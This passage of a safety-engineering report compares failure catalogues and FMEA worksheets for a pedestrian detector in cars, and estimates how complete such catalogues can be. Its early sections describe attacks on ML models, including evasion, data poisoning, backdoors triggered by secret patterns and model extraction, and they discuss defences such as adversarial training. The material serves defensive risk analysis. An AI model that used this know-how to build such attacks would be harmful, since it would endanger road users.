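| Evasion | Alters an input to the finished model | It misses someone or outputs a false box. |
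| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data to make the model worse in general | It misses more people everywhere. |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model fails on a few chosen inputs | It fails in one particular scene. |
| Backdoor | Makes the model respond wrongly to a secret pattern | It misses anyone next to the pattern. |
| Energy-latency attack | Supplies inputs that take unusually long to process | The box comes too late. |
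| Model extraction | Works out the model's details from its answers | None directly |
| Data reconstruction, membership or property inference | Works out facts about the training data | None |

The first five attacks could all injure a pedestrian, but they only add causes to the worksheet, which already lists a missing box, a false box and a late box as failure modes. Their detection ratings differ because availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary test results, while targeted poisoning and backdoors affect so few inputs that the detector can still pass those tests.

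Stealing a model doesn't change its output, so theft belongs in the security team's analysis, with at most a comment in the detector's row. A comment may be useful because a thief can develop an evasion attack on the copy and then use it on the original, since an altered input that fools one model often fools another.

Each class in the taxonomy has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, which is useful for cross-references. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues' report, so a team should look for a correction before copying identifiers from the index.

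### Tactics and techniques in ATLAS

*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit MITRE, follows the course of an attack instead. It lists 16 tactics, which are aims such as gathering information, getting access, preparing the attack and causing damage, and the techniques used to achieve them. Many of these techniques are used long before a model gives a wrong output. For example, "Search Open Technical Databases" means reading what the victim has published, which doesn't fit in any row of the detector's worksheet. "Evade AI Model" and "Poison AI Model" do fit, as causes.

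MITRE ATLAS gives every technique a maturity grade, which its *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. The grades are "feasible" (the technique has worked in a research or academic setting), "demonstrated" and "realized". MITRE grades poisoning a model as demonstrated and evasion as realized.

Converting these grades into occurrence ratings would be a mistake, because a grade reflects the evidence that a technique works, not how often anyone tries it. Each grade also covers every kind of predictive model. The entry for evasion, for example, mentions malware detectors and biometric login, which have little to do with cars.

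The effects listed for an attack also need rewriting for a safety worksheet. In MITRE D3FEND's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, attackers degrade a model with altered inputs until people lose confidence in it, and the victim wastes time and money. If the model controls an emergency brake, the same inputs could cause an injury before people lose confidence in it.

ATLAS grows quickly. The September 2025 release had 112 techniques and sub-techniques, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 170 in the May 2026 release. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that releases are now monthly and that recent work has expanded coverage of AI agents and language models. A team should record which release it used, and can skip the techniques that MITRE doesn't mark as relevant to predictive AI.

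### The case for separate lists

An occurrence rating needs a frequency. For accidental failures, a team can use the failure rate it measured on ordinary inputs. An attacker doesn't take inputs as they come, so a different quantity matters:

failure rate under attack = share of inputs on which the model is wrong after at least one change that the attacker can make

Suppose the ordinary failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the rate under attack is 600 in 1,000. An attacker will probably succeed, but neither rate measures how many people will try. That depends on what they can gain and how much money and effort an attack takes.

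Counts of attacks exist where attackers can earn money. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them aimed at unemployment benefits. Their other prominent examples of evasion outside the laboratory involve phishing and malware detectors. Researchers made the stickers that cause a model to misread a road sign. A car maker can't use ID.me's rate for attacks on a pedestrian detector, because hardly anyone makes money by confusing one.

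Even a good count could soon be out of date. Paint makes rust less likely for years, but a defence against attackers may work only until somebody finds a way round it. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed 10 methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences.

FMEA also assumes that only one thing fails at a time. Comparing the camera with radar is a good control against accidents because the two seldom fail together by chance. But an attacker can try to fool both at once, and researchers have built such attacks against models that combine several kinds of data. A detection rating that is fair for accidental misses may therefore be much too optimistic for deliberate ones.

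Road-vehicle standards make the same division. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Under the second, engineers rate the *feasibility* of an attack, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and they can do this before anyone has attempted it. But a feasible attack may never happen, so a high feasibility rating is not the same as a high occurrence rating.

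### The case for one list

Attacks and accidents can leave the same fault in a model. If someone had planted the zebra crossings in the training images, the detector's shortcut would be a backdoor. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

Real attackers may not use sophisticated methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, changes that also happen by accident.

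#### Altered inputs and random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a mathematical link between the two kinds of error. They added Gaussian noise to images, which means changing every number in the image by a random amount of typical size σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is

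d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For μ = 0.01 it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this size typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An attacker therefore needs a change only about one twenty-fourth as large as noise that causes an error once in a hundred tries. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, whereas the attacker can put the whole change into the one that matters.

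Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. They tested image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some trained normally and some trained in ways meant to make them more robust. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1 per cent errors, then ran an attack program to find the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction.

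The prediction can be far off for a single image, though. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, but the program found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the program found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that holds for any model. If a share μ of noisy images, below one half, are errors, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The theorem covers only noisy images, so only the measurements support the link for clean images.

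Later work has used noise as a defence, in a method called *randomised smoothing*, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the three kinds of defence that have held up. It gives an image the label the model is most likely to produce when random noise is added. It can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the result, though usually only for some of the test images. Vassilev and colleagues also mention a different explanation for why altered inputs fool models, which is that models rely on features people don't perceive. The two explanations are compatible, and neither accounts for every case.

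In a worksheet, a poor result on a noise test is a warning that the detector may also be vulnerable to attacks, because several published defences that failed to stop attacks had also failed to reduce errors on noisy inputs. A good result is little evidence that the detector can withstand an attack.

#### Controls that interfere with each other

A better reason for a shared list is that a control for one kind of failure can cause the other. *Adversarial training* adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. It is one of the best defences against evasion, but in experiments by Ford and colleagues it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Training an ImageNet model on noisy images raised its accuracy on noisy images from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent but lowered it on foggy ones from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent. A security team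 that hardened the pedestrian detector this way might make it miss more people in fog.

Retraining on recent data is a remedy for drift, but it also gives attackers a chance to insert their own data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators often retrain on signals from the running plant. If the safety and security teams keep separate lists and never compare them, neither team is likely to notice that the remedy for drift creates this risk.

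### Rows for the same false box

Existing analyses differ on whether to group attacks with ordinary failures. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their taxonomy. Pan and colleagues put an adversary's traps in the same table as drift, and TR 5469 lists deliberately harmful inputs beside hardware problems. Engineers have also combined failure analysis with security analysis in a method called failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which adds an attacker's threats and the system's weaknesses to the usual failure modes and causes.

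The table shows one failure of the pedestrian detector in both styles, with invented ratings. A team that works only on safety would write the first row and leave the second to its security colleagues, while a combined worksheet would include both.

| Column | Safety row | Security row |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A box where there is no pedestrian | The same |
| Failure cause | Few posters of people in the training images | The same weakness, and someone who puts up a picture to make cars brake |
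| Operational mode | Passing a bus stop with a life-size advertisement | Any road the attacker chooses |
| Effect on the system | The car brakes hard and the car behind hits it | The same |
| Severity | 8 | 8 |
| Likelihood | Occurrence: 2 per 10,000 kilometres, from test drives | Feasibility: high, since it takes no knowledge of the model |
| Detection of failure | Tests on images of posters | Tests in which staff try to fool the detector |
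| Risk-reducing measures | Comparison with lidar, which shows a flat surface | The same, if staff cannot defeat it as well |

The combined worksheet is better for a learned component, as long as the likelihood entries stay separate. Multiplying a feasibility rating by severity and detection gives a number that looks like a risk priority number but can't be compared with one.

### What changes when nobody intends the failure

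Some entries move to another column when the attacker is taken away, while others only need a different rating.

| With intent | Without intent | Change on the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker placed on a sign to make cars misread it | Dirt on the sign | From cause to operational mode |
| An input designed to slow the model down | A crowded street that takes longer to process | From cause to operational mode |
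| A secret pattern that sets off a backdoor | Surroundings in which a shortcut fails | From cause to operational mode; the fault in the model remains a cause |
| Wrong labels that an attacker has planted | Wrong labels from careless annotators | None; both are causes |

The entries that move are things that happen on the road. Cars encounter dirty signs at a measurable frequency, so a team can photograph and count them, then test the model on them. The sticker has no such frequency, because someone chose it for its effect. In both cases the model's weakness stays in the cause column.

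Wrong labels enter during development and do the same damage whether they are accidental or deliberate. Relabelling a sample can find both kinds. It won't find *clean-label* poisoning, in which the attacker alters the images but not the labels, so that attack needs its own control, such as a record of where each image came from.

Intent here means intent to make the model fail. A football fan who puts a club sticker on a stop sign has no such intent, so the sticker belongs with unintentional causes such as dirt.

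## Where do the catalogues disagree about the same failure?

Engineers who look up one failure in several catalogues may find three matching entries in one and none in another. The comparison below uses three failures:

- *Missed pedestrian.* The detector outputs no box for someone on a dark street because the training data contain few night images.
- *Misread stop sign.* A traffic-sign detector reports a stop sign on a portable stand as a roadworks sign, and the car drives on. The labelling rules told annotators to label every sign on a portable stand as a roadworks sign.
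- *New camera.* A garage replaces a broken camera with a newer type, and the pedestrian detector gets worse although its parameters are the same.

This section uses Burton's open version of the causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 because ISO charges for the original text. The safety concerns are the fourteen in Bosch's longer list.

| Catalogue | Matching entries | Worksheet column | Left for the team to work out |
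|---|---|---|---|
| *Missed pedestrian* | | | |
| Microsoft's list | Distributional shifts; common corruption; incomplete testing | Cause for the first two; detection of failure for the third | Which images are missing |
| ML FMEA | Too little data requested; too little data collected; unrepresentative test set | Cause for the first two; detection of failure for the third | Which images are missing |
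| Safety concerns | Insufficient coverage; data biases; domain mismatch | Cause | Which images are missing |
| Causal model | One chain from root cause to hazardous output | Cause, operational mode, failure mode and effect | The content of every link |
| TIDE | Missed | Failure mode | The darkness and the cause |
| *Misread stop sign* | | | |
| Microsoft's list | None | None | Everything |
| ML FMEA | Ground-truth step (2026 version only) | Cause | What is wrong with the rule |
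| Safety concerns | Insufficient labelling quality; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Cause | Whether the annotators or the rule were at fault |
| Causal model | One chain | As above | The content of every link |
| TIDE | Classification, or none if the test labels follow the same rule | Failure mode | The cause |
| *New camera* | | | |
| Microsoft's list | Distributional shifts; common corruption | Cause | What changed |
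| ML FMEA | Poor monitoring; lack of feedback; delayed updates | Detection of failure for the first two; risk-reducing measures for the third | The cause |
| Safety concerns | Domain mismatch; possibly distributional shift over time | Cause | How the images differ |
| Causal model | One chain, with the camera as root cause or triggering condition | As above | The content of every link |
| TIDE | Any of the six types, but none for a decline | Failure mode | The decline and its cause |

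The missed pedestrian fits too many entries. In the ML FMEA, the right one depends on why the data lacks night images. If nobody asked for them, the fault belongs under data requests, but if somebody asked and the drivers still collected data only by day, it belongs under data collection. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. However, Schmitt and colleagues mention the time of day only in their remedy for late requests and late collection, so a team that looks up "insufficient data" may not find it.

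The safety concerns are harder to tell apart. Abrecht and colleagues discuss rare conditions under insufficient coverage, imbalance under data biases, and underrepresented conditions under domain mismatch, so a shortage of night images fits all three concerns. The dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 also overlap. Abbaspour and colleagues treat missing night images as incompleteness, but a dataset with only a few night images is also unrepresentative. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which derives criteria for explanation methods from safety standards, covers completeness and representativeness in one criterion.

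The misread stop sign is hard to classify because every annotator followed the labelling rule. Siva Kumar and colleagues have no entry for bad labels without an attacker. The ML FMEA's advice to clean up noisy labels would not help when the labels are consistent, but the fault can be recorded under Schmitt and colleagues' newer ground-truth step. Abrecht and colleagues connect labelling quality to the gap between what developers intend and what they specify, and this second concern fits the fault better. In the causal model, the rule is an insufficiency of specification.

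The new camera could fit either of two categories in Abrecht and colleagues' catalogue. They put ageing sensors under distributional shift over time, in the open-world category, and images from a different camera under domain mismatch, in the data category. A company that assigns concerns to teams by category might therefore send problems with a worn camera to one team and problems with its replacement to another. The ML FMEA's matching entries are all missing controls. Schmitt and colleagues do recommend checks for badly calibrated sensors in the data that a team collects, but not in cars in service.

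A team can run TIDE before and after the replacement to see which errors have increased, but the team has to keep track of the cameras itself. *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of such tools, notes that TIDE by design uses only the input properties used in training. TIDE therefore cannot sort errors by lighting either.

### Different ways of dividing failures

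Most of these mismatches come from what each catalogue divides failures by. The types of distribution shift add one more way.

| Catalogue | Divides failures by | Most entries are | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's list | Intent | Attacks and other causes | Published experiments and expert feedback |
| ML FMEA | Development step | Causes and missing controls | Expert judgement |
| Safety concerns | Source of the weakness | Causes and obstacles to assessment | Published research and expert judgement |
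| Causal model | Place in the chain from cause to harm | Headings for causes, modes and effects | Deduction |
| TIDE | Overlap and class of boxes | Failure modes | Deduction from what counts as a correct box |
| Types of distribution shift | The part of the statistics that changed | Causes | Deduction |

Under the last scheme, the missed pedestrian and the new camera are both covariate shifts, because the correct label for each image is the same as before. The shared name doesn't help much, since the missed pedestrian calls for night recordings and the new camera calls for tests with that camera. The stop sign would count as a concept shift, because the same image has one label in the training data and a different correct label on the road.

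Catalogues can also disagree because their scopes differ. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA to the development of text-to-image systems, warns that the results can differ drastically with the chosen scope, so it analyses three scopes along the development process separately. The ML FMEA covers a company's work, while TIDE covers a finished model's bounding boxes.

None of the six schemes is based on counts of failures in service. The deduced schemes have the clearest boundaries, but they are poor reminders. The causal model fits all three failures because it consists of headings, and a heading such as "root cause" won't prompt anyone to record at night. The lists based on expert judgement contain such prompts, but their entries overlap.

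### How consistently people classify faults

Two people may file the same fault differently even when they use the same list. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two engineers sort 100 failures and each attributes 5 of them to labelling. They agree that 2 failures come from labelling and that 92 do not, which is 94 per cent agreement. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent, so kappa is only 0.37. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports the same effect in real data and recommends giving the percentage and a further measure alongside kappa. The low kappa is still a valid warning about rare faults, because the engineers agreed on only 2 of the 8 failures that either attributed to labelling.

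Islam and colleagues used kappa to track agreement between two of them as they classified deep-learning bugs. Kappa was close to 0 after the first 5 per cent of the posts. After a training session, it rose to 0.82 in the next round and later to more than 0.9. Half of the posts in that second round were repeated from the first, and the two kept discussing their disagreements as the work progressed. The later scores show that two people can learn to apply a scheme in the same way, but an FMEA team that has only the written definitions is closer to where these two were before the training.

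The evidence for AI incidents is thinner. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three designers of a taxonomy of AI security incidents tagged five incidents. Their agreement, measured as shared tags divided by all distinct tags used (the same ratio as IoU), ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71 and no correction for chance. They disagreed most about harm, which two of the three knew much less about. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55.

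Ratings vary as well. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compared people's scores for how much a development practice affects software quality, a task similar to rating severity. Pairs of people gave identical scores 73.56 per cent of the time (kappa 0.4) and scores within one level of each other 86.38 per cent of the time (kappa 0.69).

There seem to be no such figures for the catalogues compared above. TIDE needs them least, because a program applies its definitions.

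### Counting one fault twice

Suppose a detector misses 24 pedestrians in a night test. The perception team enters them under "distributional shifts", and the data team enters the same misses under "insufficient coverage". When somebody merges the worksheets, the shortage of night images appears to cause 48 misses and outranks another fault that caused 40. A team could just as easily undercount the fault by spreading the 24 misses evenly over Microsoft's three matching entries. Each entry would get 8, and none would reach a threshold of 10 for corrective action.

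Merged lists also mix failure modes with causes and missing controls. In a menu that offers "missed", "distributional shifts" and "incomplete testing", the first is a failure mode, the second a cause and the third a missing control. They can all describe the same failure, such as a pedestrian the system didn't detect, so the share of failures recorded under each option depends on the habits of whoever fills in the form.

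Records of real incidents have the same difficulty. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) introduced the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and applied it to 41 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, or about 155 in all. A cause that made up a tenth of these entries could have contributed to up to 38 per cent of the incidents. The annotators marked just over half of all annotations only as "potential".

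*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 188 incidents had GMF classifications by 2024. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that nobody has applied any such taxonomy to the full database. It also raises the open question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If 300 cars in a fleet have the same detector and miss someone for the same reason, the worksheet needs to record both the 300 failures and their single cause.

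### A combined worksheet

One solution is to use output types as failure modes and treat the other lists as sources of causes. The team describes each fault once in plain words, gives it an identifier, and records the catalogues' names for it as tags.

| Column | Missed pedestrian | Misread stop sign | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | No box | Wrong class | No box; misplaced box |
| Failure cause | F1: few night images | F2: the rule groups portable stop signs with roadworks signs | F3: no training images from the new camera |
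| Operational mode | Unlit street | Roadworks | Any drive after the replacement |
| Detection of failure | Separate test on night images | Test labels based on what the car must do | Test images from every approved camera |
| Tags | Distributional shifts; data requests; insufficient coverage | Ground-truth step; misalignment | Distributional shifts; domain mismatch |

TIDE supplies most of the modes, and the team adds those TIDE leaves out, such as late boxes. Catalogue entries that describe missing controls, such as incomplete testing, go into the detection column. F1 may appear in several rows, but the team counts it as one fault.

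This arrangement has no place for entries that involve no wrong output, such as model theft. It also drops the ML FMEA's order of development steps, which shows who should act. The team can keep that information by adding a column for the person responsible.

Sorting failures by output can also hide how many kinds of failure one cause produces. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) used TIDE on a detector trained with missing and badly placed labels. Correcting the badly placed labels greatly reduced localisation errors, but it also reduced missed objects. A team that listed badly placed labels only under "misplaced box" would underestimate their effects.

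A single cause cell also shortens the causal chain because it has to hold both the root cause and the resulting insufficiency. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes FMEA as suited to broad coverage rather than long chains. It cites an evaluation in which causes inferred from FMEA worksheets were less detailed than the causes experts listed.

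The most serious loss concerns causes that act together. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that simple safety analysis methods often omit complex relations, and proposes networks that give the probability of an effect under each combination of causes. The table illustrates the problem with invented night-time miss rates.

| | Enough night images | Few night images |
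|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 2% | 4% |
| New camera | 3% | 12% |

The detector's miss rate for pedestrians is 10 percentage points higher with both faults than with neither. Recording more night images would remove 9 of those points, and going back to the old camera would remove 8. If the team enters these figures in separate rows, the two remedies appear to remove 17 points in total, more than the 10 that the faults add. The team can avoid this only by testing the faults together as well as separately.

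## Can any such catalogue be complete?

A team that has merged several catalogues into one worksheet may hope that nothing is missing from it. To check, the team first has to decide what it means by "complete", because the word can refer to three different claims:

- *Complete by definition*: every possible failure belongs to one of the classes.
- *Complete for the failures seen so far*: every failure that anybody has observed has an entry.
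- *Complete for all causes*: nothing outside the list can make the component fail.

### Classes that leave nothing out

Salay and colleagues proposed a single failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. It is complete by definition, since every output is either correct or incorrect. The finer division into content and timing failures is complete for the same reason. Each step splits the cases by whether a condition holds, such as whether a box ever arrives, so no case can fall between the classes. One more class covers boxes that the detector should not have sent.

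Bondavalli and Simoncini took this approach in *Failure Classification with Respect to Detection* (1990). Pumfrey summarises their scheme in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999). A value can be correct, wrong in a way the recipient can detect ("coarse"), wrong in a way it cannot ("subtle"), or missing. Timing can be correct, early, late or infinitely late. Pumfrey points out that including both a missing value and an infinitely late one seems redundant. The classes cover every case but overlap, so two engineers could still record the same failure differently.

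Pumfrey drew on such classes for SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), his version of HAZOP for software. The analyst applies six guide words to each flow of data between two parts of a program. The examples here are for the flow from the detector to the braking controller.

| Guide word | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | No box comes for a pedestrian. |
| Commission | A box comes although nobody is there. |
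| Early | The box comes before the controller is ready to read it. |
| Late | The box comes after 180 milliseconds. |
| Detectable wrong value | The box has a negative height. |
| Undetectable wrong value | The box looks normal but is half a metre too far to the left. |

A catalogue of failure modes can be complete only relative to a requirement. If the requirement doesn't specify whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, nobody can say whether a pedestrian detector that draws no box around that person has made an omission. Completeness also depends on what counts as one output, since overconfidence shows up only across a large set of confidence scores.

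The main weakness of the classes is that they give an engineer little guidance on where to look, since a black coat, fog, a dirty lens and a careless annotator can all lead to an omission.

#### What happened when Pumfrey made the guide words more specific

Pumfrey first tried to give analysts more guidance with a detailed table, in which the guide words depended on the type of data and how the program passed it on. For example, some programs keep a value in a store that other parts of the program can read at any time. If an update is late, those parts read the previous value instead of waiting, so the table replaced "late" with "old data".

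A team of five tried this approach on aircraft software for testing and maintenance. They spent a lot of time arguing about the words and had to revise the table whenever a word did not suit the case. In the early case studies, analysts also thought of important deviations that did not fit the table. Pumfrey therefore went back to the six general classes.

The case studies were small, and this team analysed only seven data flows in two days, partly because some members did not know the design notation. Still, they illustrate a general problem. Naming particular deviations made the table more informative but also made it incomplete.

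Pumfrey also warns that guide words can make analysts complacent: "we've done all the guide words so we must have thought of everything". A team that applies "omission" to every output will have considered missing outputs, but it may have thought of only one of the twenty reasons for them.

### Assumption coverage

Engineers often design controls for only some of the possible failure modes. In *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage* (1992), David Powell introduced a measure of how safe this is:

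assumption coverage = probability that a failure is of an assumed kind, given that the component has failed

If a component fails on average once every 1,000 hours and the coverage is 0.99, failures outside the assumed modes occur on average once every 100,000 hours. Better controls for the assumed modes will not reduce that rate.

A team can raise the coverage to 1 by assuming that the component may do anything at all, but it then needs controls against anything at all. Powell showed that the additional equipment can sometimes make a system less dependable. For example, suppose that a car has several independent sensors, each with a probability *p* of failing on a journey. If a failed sensor always goes silent, two are enough, because the car can use the one that is still sending. If a failed sensor may send wrong data instead, the car needs three and a majority vote. With *c* as the coverage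 of the assumption that failed sensors go silent, the approximate probabilities that the whole arrangement fails are:

two sensors: *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *c*)

three sensors: 3*p*²

For *p* = 0.001, the two results are equal when the coverage *c* is 0.999. Two sensors are safer above that value, and three are safer below it.

The assumption that a failed detector goes silent has close to zero coverage for a learned detector, because one that misses a person usually keeps sending normal messages about everything else. Running three copies of the same model would not help, because they would all miss the same person.

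Assumption coverage is a better target for a catalogue than completeness because it accounts for how often each failure occurs. A catalogue of ten common modes may cover more real failures than a catalogue of a hundred rare ones. To estimate coverage, however, the team needs a sample of real failures that it did not use to write the catalogue.

### Failures seen so far

A team can collect failures until new ones stop teaching it anything. Researchers who analyse interviews call this point *saturation*. Suppose a team investigates 500 missed pedestrians in batches of 100 and identifies one main cause for each miss. (These figures are invented.)

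| Misses investigated | New causes | Causes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 14 | 14 |
| 101–200 | 6 | 20 |
| 201–300 | 3 | 23 |
| 301–400 | 1 | 24 |
| 401–500 | 0 | 24 |

The last batch produced nothing new, so the team may be tempted to stop. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, shows how much it may still be missing:

probability that the next failure has an unlisted cause ≈ number of causes seen exactly once ÷ number of failures investigated

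The reasoning is that the team nearly missed the causes it saw only once, so their number indicates how many similar causes it did miss. If 6 of the 24 causes have occurred once, the estimate is 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a batch of 100 has about a 30 per cent chance of containing nothing new, so one such batch is weak evidence of saturation.

The estimate does not give the number of unlisted causes. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a rough lower limit for that number:

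unlisted causes ≥ (causes seen once)² ÷ (2 × causes seen twice)

If 3 causes have occurred twice, the result is 36 ÷ 6, or 6 more causes. The list would then be at least 6 entries short, even though it accounts for almost 99 per cent of failures. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the rare causes do, since one of them may be the only fatal one.

Both estimates assume that the failures are a random sample from the conditions the team cares about. If all 500 misses come from summer drives, the calculation does not apply to snow. Reaching saturation in one source also does not rule out new failures in another. Humbatova and colleagues could have read forum posts until nothing new appeared and still have missed the 27 fault types they found only in interviews. Their survey of other developers does not show whether the list is complete, because it asked about categories already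 on the list.

### Two lists of the same failures

Groups working separately often produce their own lists of failure modes. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, identified and compared eleven sets of failure modes for digital safety systems. When two groups have studied the same thing, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many failure modes both have missed.

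Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If the first catch has *n*₁ fish, the second has *n*₂, and *m* of the second catch have marks, then:

total number of fish ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

A large overlap suggests the first catch included most of the fish in the lake, while a small one suggests there are many more.

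*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes two groups of seven hospital staff who carried out separate FMEAs of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. All of them worked for the same London NHS trust and followed the same guidelines, and each group held four 90-minute meetings.

Both groups described much the same steps, from prescribing the drug to monitoring its level in the blood. Each then listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl gives the overlap as 17 per cent, which is correct for all 100 entries, but it is 20 per cent of the 83 different failures. The groups' five highest-ranked failures did not overlap.

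Shebl did not apply capture–recapture, but the counts are all that the formula needs.

| | First group | Second group | In both lists | Different entries found | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 43 | 67 | 24 |

By this estimate, each group found about a third of the failures, and the two together found 56 per cent.

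#### Which assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the total does not change between the two catches, which is reasonable here because the groups worked in parallel on the same process. The other assumptions are more doubtful.

For the estimate to be accurate, the two groups should find failures independently. Shebl and her supervisor led both groups' meetings and gave them the same first and last steps. They tried not to influence the discussions, but the shared framework may still have led both groups to the same failures, which would make the estimate too low. But one group included a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists, so each may have found failures that the other was unlikely to consider, which would make the estimate too high.

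The estimate also assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of. Most hospital staff will think of a wrong dose, while few may think of a blood sample that reaches the laboratory just after a batch has gone through the machine. Obvious failures appear in both lists and increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

Finally, a marked fish is easy to recognise, but it can be hard to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same failure. Shebl matched "not finding the doctor to write prescription" in one list with three entries in the other about doctors failing to write one. Stricter or looser matching would change the result considerably.

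| Failures counted as common | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 208 | 120 |
| 17 | 147 | 64 |
| 25 | 100 | 25 |

The figure of 147 is therefore too uncertain to use as a target. But if Shebl's matching is right, each group missed 33 failures that the other found, and this result does not depend on assuming independence or equal chances. A single team's list can be far from complete even if the team is experienced and the process is familiar.

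#### Comparison with reported incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the groups' lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the groups had listed. This gives an assumption coverage of 59 per cent, but with so few incidents the true value could easily be 40 or 75 per cent. Staff also don't report every incident, and the ones they do report may not be typical.

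Of the nine incidents that the groups had not anticipated, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. Neither group had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, although both had listed possible causes, such as a drug being out of stock.

The first guide word in SHARD is "omission". An analyst who applied it to the step "give the drug" would have had to consider the possibility that nobody gives it. The general classes may be little help in finding causes, but here they would have prompted the groups to list a common failure that fourteen professionals overlooked.

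Asking other people to review the list was less effective. Shebl and colleagues contacted the 56 staff who were invited to join the groups but had not taken part. Only three sent comments. One noticed that the lists left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age, another questioned the scoring scales, and the third had nothing to add. A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

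### Why nobody can list all causes

A catalogue of all causes would have to include combinations. Suppose there are 20 conditions that may affect the pedestrian detector, such as rain, glare and a dirty lens, and each is either present or absent. There are 190 pairs of conditions, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in total. The detector may work in each condition alone and fail only when three occur together. A list of the 20 conditions would include those three but wouldn't show that they cause a failure together.

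The number of digital images is finite, so a complete list of failures is possible in principle, but it is impractical. Even the tiny images in CIFAR-10 consist of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. An engineer with such a list would still have to work out what the failures had in common to identify their causes.

Even a complete list would become incomplete as the world changes and new methods bring new faults. A list written before electric scooters appeared could not have included their riders. Jahan and colleagues found that about half of the faults they studied in attention-based models needed new categories.

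#### Groups of inputs that nobody has named

Catalogues omit some causes of failure because nobody knows that the affected inputs form a group. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, which treats the condition, and only 0.77 for those without one. The model was therefore worse at finding the patients who might still need treatment. The dataset had no label for chest drains, so the researchers had to suspect the problem and add the labels before they could measure it.

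Programs can search for such groups without a prior suspicion. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built one called *Domino*, which works in three steps:

1. A model trained on images and text converts each input into a list of numbers, so that inputs with similar content get similar numbers.
2. The program looks for clusters of similar inputs on which the model under test makes similar errors.
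3. It compares each cluster with a collection of phrases and picks the best description, such as "people with umbrellas".

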